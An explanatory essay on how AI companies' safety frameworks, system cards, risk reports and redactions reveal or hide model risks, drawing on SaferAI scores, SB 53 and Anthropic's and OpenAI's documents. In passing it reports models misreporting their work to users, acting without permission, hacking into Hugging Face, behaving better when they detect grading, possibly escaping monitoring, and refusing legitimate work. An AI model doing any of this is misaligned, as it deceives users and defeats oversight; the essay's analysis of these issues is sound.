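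Alignment becomes more important once a model has wider access. In late September, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done worse on alignment tests than its predecessor. According to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, the model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Evidence against the claim of safety stopped the release, as it should in a safety argument, but outsiders can't tell from this decision how much deception OpenAI would have accepted.

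A reader also needs more than one document to follow a single model from training to release. OpenAI's compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally.

### SaferAI's scores

The SaferAI study is the most detailed public test of how much of this reasoning companies provide. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs its own decisions. The four areas count equally towards the total. A framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment) on each criterion. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The team published a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

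| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
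| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice of all twelve combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The bottom row describes an imaginary company that copies the highest-scoring commitment on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by borrowing from their peers. The researchers don't know whether a practice that works at one company would work at another. They also suggest that companies with less advanced models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises, because they face less pressure to act on them.

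The gap is widest in governance, where AI companies could copy the risk officer and internal audit roles that banks and nuclear operators have long had. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, at 39%. The researchers suspect that some of the methods it needs don't exist yet.

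All twelve companies scored below 25% on risk tolerance. xAI named a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. No company combined severity with probability, so readers can't tell how large a chance of such harm a company would accept. No company documented how it had set its tolerance, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on it, so people who might be harmed had no visible part in deciding how much danger they should face.

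Companies did slightly better at modelling harm. Meta published scenarios for the catastrophes it wants to prevent, such as an AI system carrying out an entire break-in to a well-protected corporate network without human help. xAI described five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. But no company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were, and most did not explain why their frameworks covered some dangers and left out others.

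Many capability thresholds depended on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which refers to how much a model helps an attacker. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself was one of the few to include a number. A model would reach it by producing an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3, two earlier OpenAI models, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

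No company gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Commitments to protect model weights were more precise, and Amazon named the encryption standards it uses. Safeguards against loss of control were the weakest, with a median score of 6%.

No developer completed the last step of the reasoning, which is to show in advance that its safeguards would keep the residual risk below a stated tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it explained why models with certain abilities need stronger protection against theft.

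### "May consider" and "as appropriate"

Loose wording weakens the links that a framework contains. Stelling and colleagues scored "we may consider" lower than "we will", since people inside and outside a company can only scrutinise its plans in advance if it commits to them. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". In the worked example, a developer that promised only to consider holding back its chatbot if expected deaths reached 50 a year could release it anyway without breaking its promise.

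Some companies commit to developing safeguards later, which leaves outsiders with nothing to assess until the danger is close. Companies also leave final decisions to their leaders. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards, but its leadership can reject the recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. OpenAI also writes that the conclusions of its new safety reviews "may be reviewed" with that group, which doesn't commit it to doing so.

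Companies have a fair reason to keep some flexibility, because nobody knows which safeguards will work best on models that don't exist yet. Stelling and colleagues accept that, even without firm public promises, independent auditors can hold a company to account by checking what it does. Without auditors, though, outside readers can judge a company's framework only by its wording.

### Measuring risk against competitors

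Several companies judge their models partly by what other companies have already released. Google DeepMind compares its models with "widely available" ones, and Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous ability without equivalent safeguards, arguing that it would then add little to the risk.

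If each company uses the others as its baseline, they can all become more dangerous without any of them breaking its own rule. In the worked example, suppose a rival's chatbot gives each attacker a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The developer could weaken its own safeguards until its chatbot gave attackers the same chance, and argue that this gave them nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But by its own calculation, the expected deaths from its chatbot would rise from 10 to 50 a year, two and a half times its tolerance.

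The companies' defence is that a fixed limit puts whoever respects it at a disadvantage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, notes that this could happen if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument about how a company should respond when its rivals behave badly, but it doesn't show that the resulting risk is acceptable. A company that relies on it should still publish the total risk alongside the risk it adds itself. Common standards would ease the problem, and thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027.

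### How much weight the scores can bear

Stelling and colleagues deliberately used a benchmark that no AI company currently meets, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it does a third of what safety requires. They also scored only written commitments. A company with a short framework would score badly even if its practices were strong, and good promises would earn a high score even if the company broke them. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

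The criteria also measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company could earn a high mark for a precise capability threshold set far too high to catch a dangerous model. Restricting the study to frameworks also affects the ranking. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

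Some of the scores are out of date. The researchers assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which predates the February 2026 rewrite. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework too. The researchers also found that some commitments had weakened between versions. Their scores are best read as a record of what companies had been willing to put in writing by the time of the assessment.

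Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a simpler approach in 2024. Their rubric has seven broad criteria, each graded from A to F, but they did not apply it to any company. Stelling and colleagues object that a criterion such as "robustness" names a desirable quality without specifying which practices would achieve it. A company can use their own 65 criteria to see what to add, and they expect that a framework that scores well on these would also do well on the broader rubric. That seems likely, but the broader rubric has the advantage that experts could lower a framework's grade for a badly chosen threshold even if it met all 65 criteria. The experts' grades would be harder for anyone else to check, since two experts may disagree about what robustness requires. A regulator could use the detailed list to find what a framework lacks, then ask experts to judge the quality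 of what it contains.

### Whether the risks can be quantified

Developers may object that nobody can honestly put numbers on events that have never happened. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. Focusing on the first version of Anthropic's policy, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that the specific numbers in safety frameworks lack rigorous justification. A catastrophe might come from several models acting together, or from a long chain of causes in which a model played only a small part. Attempts to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour also have fundamental limits as a form of measurement.

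Readers may learn little about a model's danger from a number, even a precise one. At the start of December 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies prove their safeguards adequate before a model passes an agreed capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Even if they could, a developer would still need a model of harm to connect a perplexity score to the chance of a pandemic.

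The objection is strong against anyone who claims to know that a chatbot will cause exactly 10 expected deaths a year, but it is a much weaker reason not to set a risk tolerance, because a tolerance is a decision about how much risk to accept and doesn't have to be measured. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can't easily see it. They would accept a description of an intolerable scenario as a start. Some other links in the reasoning can already be quantified, since a company can count how often its testers get past its safeguards.

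Where the evidence is poor, a developer can publish a range. Suppose the developer in the worked example knows only that between 5 and 500 people a year will attempt an attack. With its other figures unchanged, the expected deaths range from 1 to 100 a year, and the tolerance of 20 lies inside that range. The developer therefore hasn't shown that its chatbot is safe enough, and it knows that it most needs to find out the number of attackers. If it published only the middle estimate of 10 deaths, readers would think the question was settled.

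## What users and the public can read

AI companies make the case for a model's safety across several documents. Anthropic publishes all five kinds of document in the table below. OpenAI publishes a voluntary framework, a compliance framework and system cards.

| Document | What a reader can find out | When it appears | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | What the company promises to do if a model becomes dangerous | Ahead of the models it applies to, with revisions at any time | How any particular model performed |
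| System card | How one model did in tests and which safeguards it has | With the model's release | The combined risk from all the company's models |
| Risk report | How much risk the company thinks its models pose together, and why it went ahead | Every three to six months | Most models released after the cut-off date, and whatever the company redacts |
| Roadmap of safety goals | What the company wants to improve next | Whenever the company meets or changes a goal | Whether today's safeguards are good enough |
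| Compliance framework | How the company plans to meet its legal duties | When a law requires it, with later revisions | Promises that go beyond the law |

Knowing a developer's safety framework helps readers interpret its system cards. OpenAI, for instance, explains in its compliance framework that it treats the results of one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may find better ways to use it later. A reader who knows this won't take a result below the threshold as proof that the model is harmless.

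In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each danger it tracks and its reasons for releasing the model. For models beyond the High threshold, it also promises to disclose the safeguards. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares the documents of several developers and traces how OpenAI reaches its release decision. One report assesses what the model can do, and another assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The system card condenses both reports, so readers may see the outcome without most of the evidence, but they at least know that a safeguards report exists and can ask what was in it.

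Risk reports are a newer form of disclosure. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Later that month it made regular risk reports part of its policy. These cover every model it has released, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its contribution looks small compared with that of competitors' models.

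If Anthropic decides between reports that an internal model poses much greater risks of these kinds, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so its staff could be using the model for a month before the public reads about it. OpenAI's compliance framework provides for reports on individual models. OpenAI decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but it can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

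Anthropic describes the aims in its roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments", and says it will openly grade its progress. In April it announced that it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how different rules for keeping user data could improve its safeguards. Launching projects doesn't in itself improve security, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones. It also plans to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws. This goal is more informative because it specifies a result, although outsiders would need Anthropic's data to check it.

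### Why there are two frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to set out what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law. It wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the most serious risks rather than expand it to cover every legal obligation.

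OpenAI's May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law and for advancing the science of managing severe risks. The laws also apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and OpenAI doesn't want its own policy to depend on such a limit.

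Another reason is probably that every promise in a compliance framework carries legal risk, so a company's lawyers will want to keep the promises modest. OpenAI's legal team oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework and helps decide which updates are required. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices under competitive pressure. Promises that appear only in a voluntary policy have less of that protection, because the company can rewrite the policy when it likes.

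The two frameworks also differ in the risks they cover.

| Risk | OpenAI, voluntary | OpenAI, compliance | Anthropic, voluntary | Anthropic, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Yes, three tiers | Two thresholds | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | Yes, but threat models unfinished | No separate threshold | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Yes, three tiers | No separate threshold | Yes |
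| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | One threshold | Not listed separately |
| Sabotage or loss of control | Partly, under research | Yes, three tiers | One threshold | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Not tracked | Yes, no tiers | No threshold | Not listed |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | Existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | As the law defines it |

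The compliance frameworks cover more kinds of danger than the voluntary ones, and OpenAI's also covers smaller disasters. An AI-assisted attack on a water supply that killed 200 people would be well above the threshold in OpenAI's compliance framework but far below the one in its voluntary framework. A reader who sees "catastrophic" or "severe" in one of these documents should check which definition applies.

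For biological and chemical weapons, though, Tiers 2 and 3 in OpenAI's compliance framework match the High and Critical thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's frameworks differ more. None of the four thresholds in its current Responsible Scaling Policy covers cyberattacks, so Anthropic's compliance framework is a better starting point for a hospital worried about a break-in to its computers.

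A company may list a danger but say little about it. OpenAI includes nuclear weapons but mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, because it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside classified settings. It also includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, but sets no tiers for it and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but it means the public can't learn much about this danger before a model is in use.

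### Reading about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 along with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable is the version for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The two share one system card.

An ordinary user would probably start with the launch announcement, where Anthropic reports that an automated assessment found little misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, such as deceiving users or helping them misuse the model. Anthropic says the level was similar to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, and expects Fable to behave similarly. The comparison is useful if she has used Opus 4.8 and found it honest, but without that experience she can't tell from it how often to expect Fable to mislead her.

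A user would need to read the system card to learn about a safeguard that could affect her without her knowledge. In the first version of the *System Card*, Anthropic wrote that, to avoid speeding up AI development, it had made Claude less effective at helping people develop advanced language models, for example by designing the chips that train them. It added that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", so an engineer who got a poor answer might have blamed her own question. The public found out quickly, but only because a reader of the forum Hacker News had read that far and quoted the passage there within an hour of someone posting a link to the card.

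Two days later, Anthropic changed how these safeguards worked and rewrote the description. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists this change in a changelog at the front, along with corrections to figures and spelling. One correction concerned Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Fable had done best on its "high" effort setting, not on "max" as the card had first reported. A business customer who had chosen "max" because of that result could now reconsider. Copies of the card downloaded on the first day were out of date.

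Business customers can learn more from the card because they can connect it to a particular use. A biotechnology company, for example, can find out that Fable may refuse some of its legitimate work. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Digital Applied, picks out what matters to companies that use Fable to write software: how the model fails when it runs unattended, whether a company can effectively oversee it on untrusted code, and how its behavior changes when it detects that it is being graded. The last point is important for customers who run a trial before buying, because Fable might behave better in the trial than in regular use.

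Neither reader can easily tell how dangerous Fable is to everyone else. Anthropic rated its alignment risk, the risk from the model's own harmful actions, as "very low", but gave no scale that a layperson could use to compare it with other risks. Later cards are harder to interpret because Anthropic assesses new models by comparing them with old ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and has no new worrying alignment properties, so readers need the Fable card to understand that judgement. Claude Sonnet 5 was also rated "very low", and the rating alone doesn't show that its risk was higher than for previous Sonnet models, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports.

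### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic comparison of what AI companies disclose is an annual index covering developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover what happens afterwards. One indicator is whether a company tested its model's risks before release and disclosed the results when it released the model.

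The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven of the 13 companies they scored did so. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team compiled the information itself, partly with AI agents, and people reviewed everything the agents found. Companies could then clarify their practices.

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of information | Average score | Highest score |
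|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public information | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports by seven companies, researchers' own search for six | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a very good one.

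Part of the fall from 58 to 41 may come from changes in the method. The team rewrote many of the indicators and added companies. Reports that companies wrote for the index had also raised the 2024 average, since each company used its report to disclose new information on about 17 indicators. Companies that didn't write a report in 2025 missed that chance to raise their scores. But Meta and OpenAI did write reports, and their scores still fell, by 29 and 14 points. The clearest evidence of a real decline comes from AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

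The index has limited value for judging safety. Only ten of its indicators directly concern a model's risks and the measures built into the model to reduce them. IBM's score of 95 mostly reflects its openness about matters such as data, costs and usage. Companies were better at disclosing their risk tests than their training data, but they often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. A model that saw a test's questions in training can score well without being able to do much else, but no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests of its model's abilities.

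Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that they earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources behind their models. This may be because corporate buyers, unlike individual subscribers, can make disclosure a condition of a large contract. Even so, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that a business often can't find out what content a model was trained on or how the supplier tracks problems after release. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) concludes that buyers have to depend more on testing a model during installation and monitoring it afterwards. However, the Fable card shows that a model's behaviour in a test may not be a reliable guide.

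In October 2026, Exame was still reporting the 2025 edition of the index as the current one. That edition scored models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which all came out before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has made companies more open.

### Late and missing system cards

A system card published after release is of little use to people who have already had to decide whether to trust the model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published a model card, a similar document, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later.

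Google called its release experimental, but the public was already using the model. OpenAI's reason would have been more convincing with a short card, which could have let outsiders check that GPT-4.1 added no new danger. xAI had promised to share evaluation results, and its earlier record was no better. Stanford HAI, which hosts the transparency index, found that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about the risks of their scored models or any steps they took to reduce those risks.

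California now requires publication at release for the most powerful models. Anthropic's 2026 practice also compares well with the 2025 cases. It published a card for Fable 5 on launch day, and it published one for Sonnet 5 even though Sonnet 5 was less capable than other models it had already released. OpenAI had treated a similar fact about GPT-4.1 as a reason not to publish a card.

System cards published on time still leave out what happens before release. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a card published on launch day would have come too late to warn Hugging Face. OpenAI applies its compliance framework to internal models only in some cases, when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Anthropic's 30-day rule for risky internal models addresses this gap more directly, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic itself decides that the model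 is risky enough.

### The trouble with 319 pages

The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, according to Digital Applied. Hardly anyone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday or write an email will read that. Even a specialist blogger, thezvi, writes in Don't Worry About the Vase's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that he now concentrates on what has changed, because new cards of more than 200 pages appear so often. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, and by mid-November version 5.2 had topped a ranking of AI models, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports. A careful customer would have had three versions to read about in less than six months.

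Anthropic offers shorter versions of its safety information. It opens its system cards with an executive summary and puts the main safety result in the launch announcement. Its page on voluntary commitments describes each of its safety practices in a sentence or two and names outside organisations that have tested its models, including METR and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Anthropic also designed its risk reports to present an overall judgement, so that readers don't have to piece one together from several system cards.

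These summaries are useful, but they tend to give the company's conclusions and leave out what might make a reader doubt them. METR's findings, for example, are more useful to a reader than the fact that METR tested the model. A better summary would fit on two pages and explain what the model refuses to do, what has got worse since the last version, how large a risk the company thinks it is taking and where outside testers disagreed. Anthropic already has most of this information, and it showed that it can report bad news briefly when it said Sonnet 5 was riskier than its predecessors.

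The long version is still necessary. Experts can't check a test from a two-page summary, and the Hacker News reader could not have found the hidden safeguards in a document that left them out. But experts also need time. Digital Applied's guide to the 319-page system card is dated 9 June, the same day as the card, so its writers had hours at most to study the final version. Anthropic gave some customers early access to Fable 5 to try it out. It could also give independent reviewers the system card early, so that the public could read their assessment on launch day.

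## What is withheld and how readers can tell

The 319-page system card for Fable 5 does not include everything Anthropic knows about the model. Readers can't judge the withheld text themselves, but they can ask whether the company admits that something is missing and whether anyone independent has read it.

### Reasons for withholding information

The best reason for secrecy is that some details would help an attacker. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic admits that it doesn't monitor everything its AI agents do and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic describes the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A future model that learned about the weaknesses in training might use them to escape monitoring.

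The risk of helping attackers justifies hiding how to exploit a weakness, but not the fact that the weakness exists. When Anthropic outlined its security plans in 2024, it said it would set up decoys, including fake model weights, to detect intruders. A thief who knows about the decoys still doesn't know which files they are. Once a company has fixed a weakness, the details are of little use to an attacker, so this reason for withholding them no longer applies. Neither Anthropic's policy nor SB 53 requires a company to publish the missing text at that point.

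Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding information, because keeping them mainly benefits the company. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had redacted commercially sensitive information where it judged that publication would benefit the public too little. A company can usually keep a training method secret and still publish the resulting model's test results. This is harder when the secret is itself the evidence, such as how much a company's models speed up its own research.

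Developers seldom have to withhold a conclusion to protect privacy. In August, Anthropic reported that its filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms used by about 50,000 contractors, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. Readers could see the danger without knowing anyone's name. National security is more likely to keep a conclusion from the public, because a government may classify the finding that a model helps with nuclear weapons along with the details. The public then has to rely on people with security clearance.

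A company may also fear that its admissions will end up in court, as OpenAI's did in California's lawsuit. That fear explains why a company might keep quiet, but it doesn't give the public a reason to accept the silence. A company has a better reason to withhold information when sharing it could forfeit the legal right to treat it as confidential. Anthropic says it may withhold such information even from outside reviewers, though it expects this to be uncommon.

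### What the rules allow

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits Anthropic to keeping redactions in risk reports to a minimum. It lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as possible grounds for redaction, but allows for others. Legal compliance includes contracts with third parties, so Anthropic can create a ground for redaction by signing a confidentiality agreement. Intellectual property includes "other confidential business information", which could cover a great deal.

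Since July, the policy has also required Anthropic to disclose the existence of each redaction. Anthropic aims to briefly justify each one, but warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". A reader might therefore learn only that a passage concerned public safety.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is stricter about the grounds for redaction. Developers may redact only what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. Private contracts and the risk of a lawsuit are not among these grounds. Developers must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the need for secrecy allows. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

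These rules apply to documents that the law requires, such as a compliance framework or the report that accompanies a new model. They don't automatically apply to Anthropic's voluntary risk reports. SB 53 doesn't require developers to file the full text with the state, but under the five-year rule it should still exist if a dispute arises. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) reports that New York's legislature went further, passing a bill in 2025 that would have let state officials demand unredacted safety protocols. The law firm also warns developers that excessive redaction could undercut their disclosures.

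Signatories of the EU Code of Practice publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safeguards less effective if made public. Summarizing gives them more discretion over what to withhold than redacting does, because readers of a summary usually can't see where something is missing.

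### Who sees the fuller versions

A developer can still show information it withholds from the public to people it trusts or people who have a right to check its work. The table shows how Anthropic's policy and SB 53 divide information about the company's risks.

| Reader | What they see |
|---|---|
| The public | The risk report with redactions marked |
| Staff with regular clearance | A minimally redacted report |
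| At least 200 employees | The full report |
| Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body | The report, the internal feedback on it and the decisions based on it |
| Outside reviewers, when Anthropic uses them | The report, minus anything Anthropic must withhold by law or to protect its legal rights |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company |

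Hundreds of Anthropic's employees can read the full report, but California regulators have no automatic right to see it. Until July, Anthropic had promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed this group because the company was growing and some information relevant to its risk assessment was too sensitive to share so widely. The change is a sensible precaution against leaks, but fewer people can now notice if the public version is misleading.

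Anthropic must get a full external review of a report only when the report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and is also "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully decide whether they agree with its conclusions. This is a good test, but Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or the Trust decides whether a report meets it. Different reviewers may also read different sections, so no single outsider might read the whole report.

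The Trust can request a review even when the policy doesn't require one. It hadn't requested one for the August report when thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recommended that it at least do so next time.

### What regulators keep confidential

People in California can normally request documents from state agencies under the California Public Records Act. SB 53 exempts some documents from that act, including developers' reports of critical safety incidents, their reports on the risks of internal use, and reports from employees who raise concerns under SB 53. A journalist can't use a records request to find out what a company told the state about an escaped agent.

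The California Legislature explains in the law that these documents are withheld because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. The office or the attorney general can share incident reports and employees' reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider risks such as the loss of trade secrets.

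From 1 January 2027, the office must also publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The office will anonymise and combine the information, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

Confidentiality may encourage companies to report problems frankly, and officials need to hear about a dangerous flaw before attackers do. But the exemption covers whole documents, including parts that would be harmless to publish. The law could have required the state to publish these reports with the dangerous details removed, just as it lets companies redact their own documents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. For incidents, the public has to trust both the company and the officials who check it.

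### Redactions in Anthropic's reports

The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes an appendix titled "[Appendix redacted]", between one on protection levels and another on the security of model weights. Readers can tell from the list that an appendix is missing, but not what it was about or how long it was.

Anthropic also removed five passages from the report's section on automated research. METR, which reviewed that section, could read them. METR also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The public couldn't repeat this check even with the five passages restored, because METR also relied on information from outside the report. The public may still benefit from METR's work, since METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version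 in the ways its updated review had anticipated.

For the August report, Anthropic had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review the section on the risk that models will pursue harmful aims of their own. Clubic reports that the model had access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, confidential documents and source code. Its review, which took 24 minutes, found the section honest and broadly faithful to what Anthropic believes internally. But it objected that Anthropic had redacted the whole account of one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment. According to the review, Anthropic could have published an abstract version, and "the public record is poorer for its absence".

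The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic published that objection and called the review's criticisms fair. The review was written by a Claude model, which is not an independent judge of Anthropic, and it begins by acknowledging this conflict of interest. The objection is still more useful to readers than a redaction alone, because they learn from it that the missing incident could affect what they think of the conclusion.

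The most consequential redactions were Anthropic's, in METR's November report on how much AI speeds up the company's research. They limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR had studied internal company data over about eleven weeks and interviewed employees, and it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

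In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the redactions also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. He quotes a statement that the redactions cover some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Outsiders can't recover the missing information by studying the models Anthropic has released. He notes that one could argue from those models alone that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

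Readers therefore have METR's word for the conclusion but can't follow all of its reasoning. This is better than having only Anthropic's word, and METR was at least open about the problem. It had reached the opposite verdict on an earlier project with several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a "redaction summary statement" that nothing important to METR's conclusions is missing, except where the report notes otherwise. Every reviewer with access to the full text could write a statement like this, which any reader can understand.

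### Silent omission

Readers can ask what a marked redaction hides, but they may never notice if a company simply leaves something out. In December 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model with a system card that didn't mention any pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* suspected that the company hadn't run any, but acknowledged that it might have run them without publishing the results. The uncertainty matters more for a model like v3.2 because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards, and DeepSeek can't take it back.

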